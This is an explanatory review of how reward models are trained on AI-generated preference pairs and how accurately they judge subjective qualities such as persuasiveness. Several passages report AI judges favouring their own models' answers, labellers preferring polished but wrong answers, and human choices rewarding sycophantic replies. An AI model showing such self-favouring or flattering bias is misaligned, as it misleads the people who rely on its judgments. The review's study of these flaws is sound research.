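# Training Reward Models on AI-Generated Preference Pairs, and Their Accuracy on Subjective Qualities

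## What a reward model learns from preference pairs, and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt. Developers of large language models use the scores to rank answers, choose training data and train another model to give answers that score well. Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. People supplied the labels in early systems. Language models now supply some of them, largely because human labelling is expensive, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes.

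Comparisons let developers train a language model toward goals that nobody can write down. A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so developers first teach it to answer questions by having it imitate example answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This works as long as someone can write the example. But a clear explanation or a kind tone has no formula to optimise and often no single answer to imitate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the core intuition for using comparisons, which is that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. A comparison also shows the model what to avoid, which an example to imitate can't do.

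Some raters instead give each answer a score out of five. But according to *Lecture 8*, Lambert's slides accompanying the book, almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps the scores as supplementary data. Converting scores to pairs loses the strength of the preference. The pair records only that answer A won, whether the rater found it slightly or vastly better.

### From prompts to a trained model

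The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI's InstructGPT established its usual form in 2022. A language model writes two or more answers to each of a set of prompts, and a labeller decides which is better. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs. Developers then take a language model, usually the one that has just been trained to answer questions, and add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They train this model on the pairs, usually in a single pass because further passes risk overfitting. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a widely cited test of reward models, that extra passes can help.

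In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original model discourages the policy from writing odd text that happens to score well. Best-of-n selection is simpler and doesn't change any model. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

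In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used best-of-n selection to make chatbots more persuasive. At every turn of a conversation about a political issue, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and a reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect on the listener's opinion. With two open Llama models, this moved opinions 2.32 percentage points further than without selection. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations in which participants reported their opinions before and after, not on preference pairs. A reward model can evidently help make chatbots more persuasive, but it is much less clear whether one can learn to do this from pairs of texts.

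### The Bradley–Terry model

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They gave every item a hidden strength, and set the chance that one item beats another equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the model takes the form that nearly all reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

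The chance that a judge picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is much higher, it is close to 100%.

Suppose the prompt asks for an essay persuading a town to build a tram line, and the reward model gives essay A a score of 1.2 and essay B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8. Since e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, the formula gives 1 / 1.45, so the model predicts about a 69% chance that a judge will choose A. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Training uses a loss function derived from this formula to raise the labelled winner's score relative to the loser's.

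The formula assumes that each answer has a single strength and that people's choices are noisy readings of it. This assumption matters a good deal for questions of taste. Lambert's slides list several ways in which real preferences violate it. They drift while people are labelling, they depend on how the question is framed, and they can run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of single numbers can reproduce a circle. The 69% is also ambiguous, because the two essays would get the same scores whether one reader wavers between them or, out of a hundred readers, 69 firmly prefer A and 31 firmly prefer B.

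### Scalar and generative reward models

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer and no written reasoning. A generative reward model gives its verdict as text. It typically reads the prompt and both answers together, then outputs "A" or "B", with or without written reasoning first. Any general chatbot can serve as one when prompted to judge, and developers also train models specifically for the job.

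A generative model that reads two answers at once can favour one for coming first, which researchers call position bias. A scalar model avoids this because it reads each answer alone. It also needs only 12 scorings to choose the best of 12 answers, whereas a generative model that compares every pair needs 66 verdicts, or 132 if it judges each pair in both orders.

It is unsettled which kind of reward model judges better, and the answer seems to depend on the test. According to Lambert's textbook, generative models tend to do worse on standard reward-model tests. But on the creative-writing pairs of *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, the best of seven reward models was a generative one that reasons before giving its verdict, with 81.8% accuracy on the English pairs.

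### Pairwise accuracy and the coin flip

That 81.8% is a pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model picks the answer labelled as better. A scalar model scores both answers, and the pair counts as correct if the answer labelled as better has the higher score. A model that gets 530 pairs right out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 53%.

Random guessing between two answers matches the label 50% of the time, whether the label came from a careful panel or was itself random. Malik and colleagues put one right answer among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, partly to leave more room between weak models' scores and chance. A model can also score below the guessing rate. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will do worse than chance on a test whose labellers liked short ones.

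Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5, although the Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher-scored answer a 50.2% chance of being preferred in the first case and 99.3% in the second. Accuracy also doesn't allow for two answers being equally good. Malik and colleagues built a separate set of questions to test this, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and must leave a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Many pairs of essays also have no clear winner, which most tests don't fully account for, and a forced label on such a pair is close to arbitrary.

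Developers ultimately want a better language model, and a reward model's accuracy is only loosely linked to that goal. Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it measures agreement with labels, which are themselves a proxy for a better language model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on their test closely tracked the results of best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, however, the top-scoring reward model could still be a poor choice, because results were significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

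### Three places where an AI can enter

An AI can write the answers, label them, or grade the trained model. Each of these roles can go wrong separately, though people often call them all "AI feedback". In *Beyond Correctness*, 20 language models wrote the answers and trained human annotators scored them. Other projects have people choose among human texts and use an AI only to grade the trained model. A strong model can also do all three, which is now tempting for anyone with a small budget.

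Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show how tangled the roles can become. They trained a large evaluator on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, and it agreed with held-out vote rankings 79% of the time. The evaluator then relabelled other story pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The small models in turn labelled fresh stories that a policy wrote during its own training, and the large evaluator rated the policy. So one model supplied the training labels and also marked the final exam, and the team say plainly that their results hold relative to that evaluator and not to human readers in general. Within those terms they found something awkward for anyone who picks a reward model by its accuracy. Small models that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed pairs at every size, yet the ones that answered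 directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. (The two kinds also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning itself may not be to blame.)

Using the same AI to write the training data and judge the trained model can inflate the results. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the copies against one another. In most pairings, a judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers. The bias measure compares a judge's win rate for its own copy with the average of both judges' rates. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess was 23.6% for one small model and 27.9% for another, while between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The bias was largest on subjective questions. These were language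 models, not reward models, but a reward model trained and tested on the same AI's labels risks the same bias.

### What makes a quality subjective

Anyone can check that 17 × 24 is 408, so choosing between a right and a wrong answer doesn't require a vote. The two tram essays may both be accurate and grammatical, but no procedure a person could run on the text would show which is more persuasive. Lambert makes the same point by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, is better.

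The boundary between objective and subjective judgments is gradual. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a scale that runs from counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document to judgments for which raters must draw on their own background and beliefs. At the subjective end, instructions can't fully define the concept without making the task artificial. Persuasiveness is an odd case on this scale because whether an essay changes readers' minds is a matter of fact, but a labeller who has only the text has to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues measured such effects in tens of thousands of people.

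The word "subjective" covers two different situations. In one, raters agree but cannot say why. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) divides preferences into what a check can confirm, what people can put into words, and a tacit remainder. It found that choices by expert curators were the easiest to put into words. For the remainder, it borrows the idea of collective tacit knowledge, which means norms that a group shares and feels but doesn't state, because they change too often to write down. A reward model should do fairly well when raters agree in this way, since their consistent labels give it a pattern to learn, even if no one could write that pattern into a judge's instructions.

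In the other, raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two public datasets and found real disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They traced most of it to causes such as differing preferences about length or format, and prompts with several fair readings. Rater error was a minor cause. Yet, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out, the major public preference datasets keep either one rater's vote or a single consensus label, so the disagreement is lost before training. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models scored the disputed pairs about as decisively as the undisputed ones, even when the training data included every vote.

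Agreement also depends on who is judging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges of prose often cited the same trait when explaining a choice. When comparing human passages with passages from AI models working from a prompt, the experts preferred the human ones 82.7% of the time, while lay readers preferred them 44.0% of the time. A reward model trained on the experts' labels would appear inaccurate when tested on the lay readers' labels, even if it had learned the experts' preferences perfectly.

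### A score of 53%

Suppose a team wants a reward model for persuasiveness. A strong language model writes several thousand pairs of essays and labels the more persuasive one in each. The team trains a scalar reward model on these pairs and tests it on 400 new pairs labelled by people. The reward model agrees with the human label on 212 pairs, or 53%. Random guessing would get 200 right on average and would quite often get 212 or more.

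Such scores are not rare. Reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks of an older standard benchmark, but the four scalar models in *Beyond Correctness* averaged 52.7% on writing pairs chosen so that neither answer had errors that would mark it as the worse one. The essay team's 53% is consistent with several explanations, which call for very different remedies. The training labels may carry almost no information about persuasiveness. Or they may be sound labels of something else, such as how convincing an essay sounds, while the test records whether it changed anyone's mind. The test may be too small, or its labels too poor, to show what the model has learned. The model may be unable to learn the difference from the pairs it had. Or the readers may not agree with each other, in which case even a perfect model would hit a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that the test's inconsistent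 labels allow.

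## Having a stronger model label pairs of answers

A team that wants a reward model for persuasiveness can pay people to pick the more persuasive essay in each of thousands of pairs, or it can have a strong language model pick. Training a reward model on the AI's choices and then using it to train a policy is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate that labelling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human annotator, at 2023 prices.

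### The first AI-labelled preferences

The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The team kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model label harmlessness. A chatbot wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer. Another language model then read the conversation, a written principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), and the team recorded the probability it gave each letter. The team drew the principle for each pair at random from a set of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Varying the principle gave a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout. The labeller was an ordinary pretrained model, and the practice of using a stronger model than the one being trained came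 later.

The team trained one reward model on these labels together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human labels, though, because they recorded a slightly different quality from the one in the test. The workers who judged the finished chatbots had instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one. The workers who supplied the human training labels had no such instructions, so they could prefer a reply that refused to engage because it was harmless.

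Too much training against the AI labels made the chatbot overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

### From two answers to a label

A developer can take both answers from one model or draw them from several. Bai and colleagues sampled both from the chatbot they were about to train with reinforcement learning, so that the reward model would learn from the kind of text it would later score. But two answers from one model are often similar, which makes them hard to rank. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a large open dataset with labels from GPT-4, instead used four models for each of its 63,967 prompts, picked at random from a pool of 17. Answers from models of unequal ability are easier to rank, but a reward model can then do well just by recognising the better model's style. To make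 that harder, the pool included models of several sizes from the same family, so that the same style appeared in both good and bad answers.

The prompt also has to give the labeller a criterion for choosing between the answers. Lee and colleagues' prompts begin with an introduction that describes the task, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. The rest of the prompt contains the source text, the two answers and a cue to name the preferred one. The team compared versions of this prompt by measuring how often labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, matched human labels.

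| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Plain question, two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Plain question, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Changing the wording moved agreement by less than three points on any task, while the gap between judging summaries and judging helpfulness was about nine. Asking for reasoning first usually helped a little but made the output longer. But adding eight worked examples cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 separate chains of reasoning cut it from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. The size of the labeller mattered more than any of these changes. Agreement on summaries fell to 73.8% with a smaller version of PaLM 2 and to 62.7%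 with the smallest.

Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers instead of choosing between them. GPT-4 read four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score and giving a rationale for each rating. It also read each answer alone and gave it a single overall score. Reward models trained on the two sets of labels did about equally well on three of four human-labelled tests. On the fourth, the model trained on the separate aspect ratings scored 65.2% and the other scored 62.0%, perhaps because seeing the answers side by side made GPT-4's ratings more consistent.

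AI labellers also show position bias, meaning that their choice can depend on the order in which the answers appear. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the summary shown first and the smaller ones the second, so no fixed correction would work for all of them. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of labelling runs. For example, if the labeller gives tram essay A a 90% chance of being the more persuasive when A comes first, but only 30% when A comes second, the average is 60%.

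The developer can now record a hard label ("A wins") or a soft one (60% for A). Soft labels come from the probabilities that the labeller assigns to the two possible verdicts, rescaled to add up to one, so the developer needs access to those probabilities. Training then uses a version of the Bradley–Terry loss with the soft label p in it:

loss = −p × log(sigmoid(d)) − (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

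This loss is smallest when sigmoid(d) equals p, so the ideal score gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), or about 0.41 for p = 0.6. A hard label sets p = 1, and no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even if the labeller could barely choose.

Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, judging by the quality and variety of the chatbot's replies. But soft labels work poorly when the labeller reasons before choosing, because a labeller that has just written out an argument for A will give A a probability near 100%, even if the choice was close. The team's crude fix was to force every such probability into the range from 40% to 60%. This caps the ideal gap between the two answers' scores at 0.41, so the reward model learns which answer won but almost nothing about by how much. Without the cap, the chatbot learned to give more extreme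 replies.

Finally, the developer can discard pairs on which the labeller's verdict changes with the order of the answers. This matters most with hard labels, since a soft label for such a pair will often be near 50% and do little harm. Discarding pairs shrinks the dataset and changes the mix of pairs in it, and the second effect is the bigger problem for subjective qualities.

### How AI labels compare with human ones

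Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of AI and human labels. They had PaLM 2 Large label pairs that humans had already labeled, trained one reward model on each set of labels, and used each reward model to train a policy. Human evaluators preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-label policy's 73% of the time. Both policies wrote longer summaries, which explained some of the gain, and correcting for length lowered the win rates to 59% and 61%. For helpful dialogue, the win rates were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, neither had a significant lead. The AI-label policy did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy.

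On held-out human labels, the reward model trained on AI labels was less accurate than the one trained on human labels at judging summaries (74.2% against 79.3%), helpfulness (67.8% against 76.0%) and harmlessness (69.7% against 72.1%), yet the policies trained with it were as good or better. The less accurate reward model also led to the preferred policy when the team compared two labelling prompts. Labels from a plain question gave a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, and labels from detailed instructions with reasoning gave one with 74.2%, but evaluators preferred the policy trained with the second model 59% of the time.

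These tasks are fairly easy. To measure the labeller's agreement on summaries, the team kept only pairs where the human rater was highly confident. They also tried a dataset labelled by votes in online forums, but after correcting for length, neither the human labels nor the AI labels produced a meaningful improvement.

People disagree about general chatbot answers too, and GPT-4 seems to agree with a person about as often as another person would. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random guessing would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student on 59.7% of pairs, while any two students agreed on 54.7% to 58.1%. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6%. A labeller can therefore disagree often with one person and still predict fairly well what most people would choose.

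The labeller can also replace the reward model. Lee and colleagues had it rate each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. When both methods used the same small labeller, evaluators preferred the summaries from this direct method 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from the early ones it learned from. However, the direct method has to call the labeller for every answer during training, whereas labelling pairs for a reward model is done only once.

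### When agreement depends on the prompt

An average agreement rate can hide categories in which the labels are unreliable. In *HRLAIF*, a study from Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to label pairs of answers to Chinese and English prompts. They asked it to reason about each pair and showed it the answers in both orders. People then checked 500 pairs in each main category. The labels were right on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. The model tended to favour answers that were more detailed and more attractively written, whether or not they were correct. Using both orders couldn't correct this bias, because it doesn't depend on which answer comes first.

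The errors carried through to the policy. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more often than the reverse, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 points, or 11 answers on a test of 240 prompts. The improvement was mostly in style. The team then changed the labelling for mathematics and multiple choice. They checked each final answer against a known solution, ranked right answers above wrong ones, and asked the labeller only to compare the reasoning behind right answers. Label accuracy rose to 80% and 82%, and satisfaction ended 2.08 points, or five answers, above where it had started.

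No such fix exists for the tram essays, because there is no known solution to check them against. Mathematics is no longer where model labels are least reliable. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found language models more reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code. Newer models working without human guidance matched the team's human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones.

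### A separate reward model for each quality

A general label for "the better answer" mixes many qualities. A developer who wants a reward model for just one quality can keep the same pairs and ask the labeling model about that quality alone. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs separately on each of 12 principles, including factuality, empathy, sycophancy and conciseness. Williams trained a separate reward model on each set of labels. Most of these were small add-ons to a shared base model, so they took up little extra memory. Williams then tried several formulas for combining the 12 scores into one reward, including a weighted average, the lowest score and the median, and found no clear difference between them.

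All these combinations predicted human preferences better than a single reward model trained on general principles. The combined models built on GPT-2-medium, a small and old model, slightly outperformed a single reward model built on a model with about 20 times as many parameters. Crowdworkers also preferred a chatbot trained on the combined scores by a large margin. Separate scores let a developer see and change how much each one counts. When Williams fitted the weights to human choices, only the sycophancy model got a negative weight, which indicates that people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answers. A developer could set that weight to zero without collecting any new labels.

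The single-principle models were generally much more accurate than the models of overall human preference, but their accuracy was measured against GPT-3.5's own labels for each principle. High accuracy here means that the reward model can reproduce the labeller's idea of empathy, for example, which may differ from other people's. Some of the 12 sets of labels also correlated fairly strongly with each other. If a labeller gives nearly the same labels for "more persuasive" and "better written", a reward model trained on the persuasiveness labels will learn to favour good writing rather than persuasiveness. A team that wants only one quality can instead generate pairs that differ by design in that quality.

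### Human guidance for 40 million pairs

By 2025, public datasets held tens of millions of preference pairs. Most contained AI-written text, and their quality varied widely. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs and kept 26 million, using people to guide the AI labelling.

The team began with up to a million pairs. Language models attached notes to each one, giving the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user seemed to want, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Human annotators checked some of the pairs using these notes, search engines and other language models. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs, found where it disagreed with the human-checked ones, and added more pairs similar to those it got wrong. A group of language models labelled these after reading up to eight similar pairs with human labels.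 After eight rounds, the team trained a second reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair passed if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model so far.

The resulting eight-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks the team used. It was a plain scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the gain came from the data. Reversing the labels on some of the rejected pairs and adding them back improved the model further.

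In ablations, the team removed one part of the procedure at a time and found that much of the improvement depended on people. In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds, a version without any human guidance levelled off at 74 to 75, while the full method reached 83. But people also needed the notes and tools. Annotators who had them improved the reward model by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two answers. The team could not afford the strongest reasoning models at this scale, so a newer labeller might need less help.

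This is strong evidence that guided labelling works in general, but much weaker evidence that it works for matters of taste. Creative writing made up 4.1% of the data, and about three-quarters of the pairs were objective. That balance was partly deliberate, because the annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded any they couldn't decide on.

### What agreement filters remove

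*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba study entirely about taste, used the same kind of filter. The team started with over 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders and explained its choice. The team kept a pair for the first stage of training only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's label. About 1,400 pairs passed, or roughly 35%, compared with the 25% expected if each verdict were random.

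On the project's test set, Gemini agreed with screenwriters 60% of the time. If that rate also holds for the training pairs, we can roughly estimate how often its consistent verdicts were wrong. Gemini was consistent and right on 35% of the pairs, and each pair on which it contradicted itself counts as half right. To bring the total to 60%, the contradictory pairs must make up about 50%, which leaves 15% on which Gemini was consistent and wrong. About three in ten of its consistent verdicts would therefore have gone against the screenwriter, so consistency is only weak evidence that a label is right.

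For extra training data, the team had several strong models, including Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4, judge unlabelled pairs in both orders, and kept only the pairs on which every verdict agreed. These pairs had no human labels to catch mistakes the models shared. The finished generative reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, ahead of Gemini and of Claude at 62.0%. Scalar models trained for comparison scored 51.8% to 54.1%. It is hard to tell how much the consensus filter contributed, because the team also returned the roughly 2,600 rejected screenwriter pairs, with their human labels, to the second stage of training.

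Such a filter removes near-ties and pairs that confused the labeller for no good reason, which is mostly a gain. But it also removes pairs on which people with different tastes would disagree, and pairs on which experts see a difference that the models don't detect. The remaining pairs are those the models agree on, including any they agree on because of a shared bias. If they all prefer longer essays, for example, a pair with one long and one short essay will easily pass the filter. In the tram example, the filter would probably keep pairs in which one essay is plainly better and drop pairs of competent essays with different approaches. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs could then do badly on a test made of competent essays, even though all its training labels looked clean.

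Human-labelled datasets have the same problem. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 samples, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five human judgments for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. If even those were far apart, they dropped the pair, because the task might be "overly subjective" or annotators might have missed something important. Yet Zhang and colleagues had found that rater error was only a minor cause of such disagreement.

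There is still a case for filtering out contested pairs. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text format. They published no figures for this and called the finding under-studied. They also said that not all of their discarded pairs were wrong or useless, and that their method may miss minority preferences. A gentler option is to keep contested pairs with soft labels near 50%, although a single probability doesn't show whether individual readers were unsure or disagreed with each other.

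### Whether the labeller sets the ceiling

Wang and colleagues object that a dataset like UltraFeedback can be no better than the model that labelled it. They point out that GPT-4 scores only 86.0% on RewardBench, the older standard test of reward models, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels. They also note that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. The same paper says that GPT-4 decided some of RewardBench's correct answers, so the 86.0% is not very reliable and, if anything, is too high.

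A reward model can average out its labeller's random errors, but it will learn the consistent ones. Suppose a labeller picks the wrong essay 30% of the time, at random. The better essay still wins 70% of the labels, so with enough pairs a reward model can learn the right order and become more accurate than its labeller. Lee and colleagues report a possible example, in which labels from the smallest PaLM 2 matched human choices 62.7% of the time and the reward model trained on such labels reached 66.4%, though on a different set of pairs. But if the labeller always favours the longer essay, more pairs will only teach the reward model to prefer length more consistently.

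Working with large curated datasets, Liu and colleagues combined all their AI labellers into a single judge, which averaged 86.0 across the seven benchmarks. Their best reward model averaged 88.6, mostly because it did better on benchmarks that involve subjective judgment. But the reward model had human guidance, so this result doesn't show that a model trained on AI labels alone can outperform its labeller.

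The same team also trained a reward model on each of the popular public datasets. Across the benchmarks, the model trained on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, averaged 68.8, and the one trained on the human-labelled HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2. UltraFeedback therefore did not fall behind, despite the supposed ceiling. Most of these benchmarks also have synthetic or automatic labels, but one uses votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. On that benchmark, the HelpSteer3 model scored slightly higher than the UltraFeedback model, 65.5% against 64.4%, and a model trained on other Chatbot Arena votes scored 69.4%.

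Cui and colleagues had seen something similar. When they added public human preference data to UltraFeedback, their reward model gained four to seven points on the three tests from the same sources as that data, but only 0.1 on the one test with no matching training data. For a team that will test its persuasiveness model on readers' choices, some training labels from the same kind of reader may help more than a better AI labeller.

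## Generating pairs that differ by design

Instead of ranking two similar essays, a team can ask a language model for one persuasive essay and one unpersuasive essay, and record the persuasive one as the winner. The label for this contrastive pair comes from the prompts, so no person or AI has to compare the finished texts.

### Positive and negative prompts

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) designed the best-known version, RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), to work without a strong labeller. In one of their examples, a user wants to make an offensive claim about someone, and LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, wrote two answers that both helped. When the same model labelled the pair, it gave one answer a 57.7% chance of being better. About 60% of its other labels were even less decisive, so most of its labels were close to guesses.

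RLCD runs each prompt twice, each time adding a short description of the reply. The positive prompt might ask for a "harmless response" and the negative prompt for a "harmful response". For harmlessness, the team wrote 16 pairs of descriptions to match the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI*, and drew one pair at random each time. To sharpen the contrast, they also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies in the conversation. RLCD always labels the answer to the positive prompt as the better one, then trains a reward model on the pairs in the usual way.

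The team give two rules for writing the prompts:

1. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality.
2. The two prompts should otherwise look as alike as possible, so that the answers differ as little as possible in other respects.

They found that the second rule often deserved more attention, because small differences in the prompts already produced large differences in the answers. In early experiments, the descriptions mentioned politeness, and the trained model learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the team removed many of those mentions. For the tram essays, "write a persuasive essay" and "write an unpersuasive essay" satisfy both rules, while asking for "a stirring speech by a famous orator" and "a dull memo" would satisfy only the first.

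RLCD trades hard examples for cleaner labels. A reward model can learn a lot from two answers of nearly equal quality if the label is right, but a weak labeller often mislabels such pairs. The answers in a contrastive pair differ more, so fewer pairs are mislabelled, but the reward model learns less about how to judge similar answers.

To compare the methods, the team trained LLaMA-7B on pairs from each. People compared the resulting policies on 200 examples per test, using an eight-point scale. The scores below add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. The two columns differ only in the size of the model that made the pairs.

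| Test | RLCD / RLAIF, pairs from 7B model | RLCD / RLAIF, pairs from 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 4.71 / 4.29 |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 4.64 / 4.36 | 4.50 / 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 4.51 / 4.49 |
| Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 4.76 / 4.24 |

The negative answers were useful. RLCD beat, on helpfulness, a policy trained only to imitate the positive answers, by 5.73 to 3.27 with the small generator and 5.72 to 3.28 with the large one.

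RLCD's harmlessness reward model was only slightly more accurate than chance. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs, it was right 52.4% of the time with the 7B generator and 55.9% with the 30B one. The RLAIF reward models did worse than chance, at 35.6% and 45.7%. Yet people judged the policy trained with RLCD's 52.4% model less harmful than the original LLaMA, by 5.44 to 3.56.

### When the generator is strong

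RLCD's lead over RLAIF nearly disappeared with the larger generator, probably because the larger model was also a better labeller. To test this, Yang and colleagues kept the contrastive pairs but had the generator relabel them after reading both answers. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels at least 75% of the time on every test. At 30B, it preferred that policy only 54.6% of the time on harmlessness, 47.3% on helpfulness and 36.4% on story outlines. The outline result is doubtful because GPT-4 also preferred RLAIF's outlines to RLCD's 64% of the time, while people slightly preferred RLCD's.

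Today's generators are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so a team can no longer assume that its labeller is too weak to judge close pairs. It could relabel its contrastive pairs, or ask for answers that are closer together, as RLCD suggests for strong labellers. Contrastive prompts still let the team control which quality differs.

Pairs that differ by design may also still give better labels. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used PaLM 2 Large to generate pairs with both RLCD and RLAIF. It trained four small reward models on each method's pairs for three tasks, and RLCD's pairs gave higher accuracy than RLAIF's in all 12 cases, by about 2 to 11 points.

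Strong generators can also cause the opposite problem. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that an AI labeller's pairs had stopped helping, probably because every model writing the answers was too good, so the better and worse answers no longer differed in a meaningful way. The open model's developers got better results once they deliberately widened the gap.

### Choosing the label before writing the answer

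In Shen and colleagues' own method, RMBoost, a language model first answers the prompt as usual. The team then decides whether the second answer should be better or worse, and the model writes it with the first answer in view. For this step, the model gets a list of aspects of quality, such as accuracy and coverage, with instructions to change the answer on a few of them. In one example, the first summary of a Reddit post mentions that a family had already called their breakdown service when a police officer made them use another towing firm. The deliberately worse summary leaves out the family's call. As an optional last step, an AI labeller checks the pairs and removes doubtful ones.

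Reward models trained only on RMBoost's synthetic pairs beat those trained only on RLCD's in seven of the 12 cases, tied in one and lost in four. Both did worse in every case than models trained on the datasets' own pairs, by two to 18 points. But adding RMBoost's pairs to those datasets raised accuracy in all 12 cases, while adding RLAIF's pairs lowered it in all 12. This suggests that pairs that differ by design are more useful as a supplement to existing pairs than as a replacement for them.

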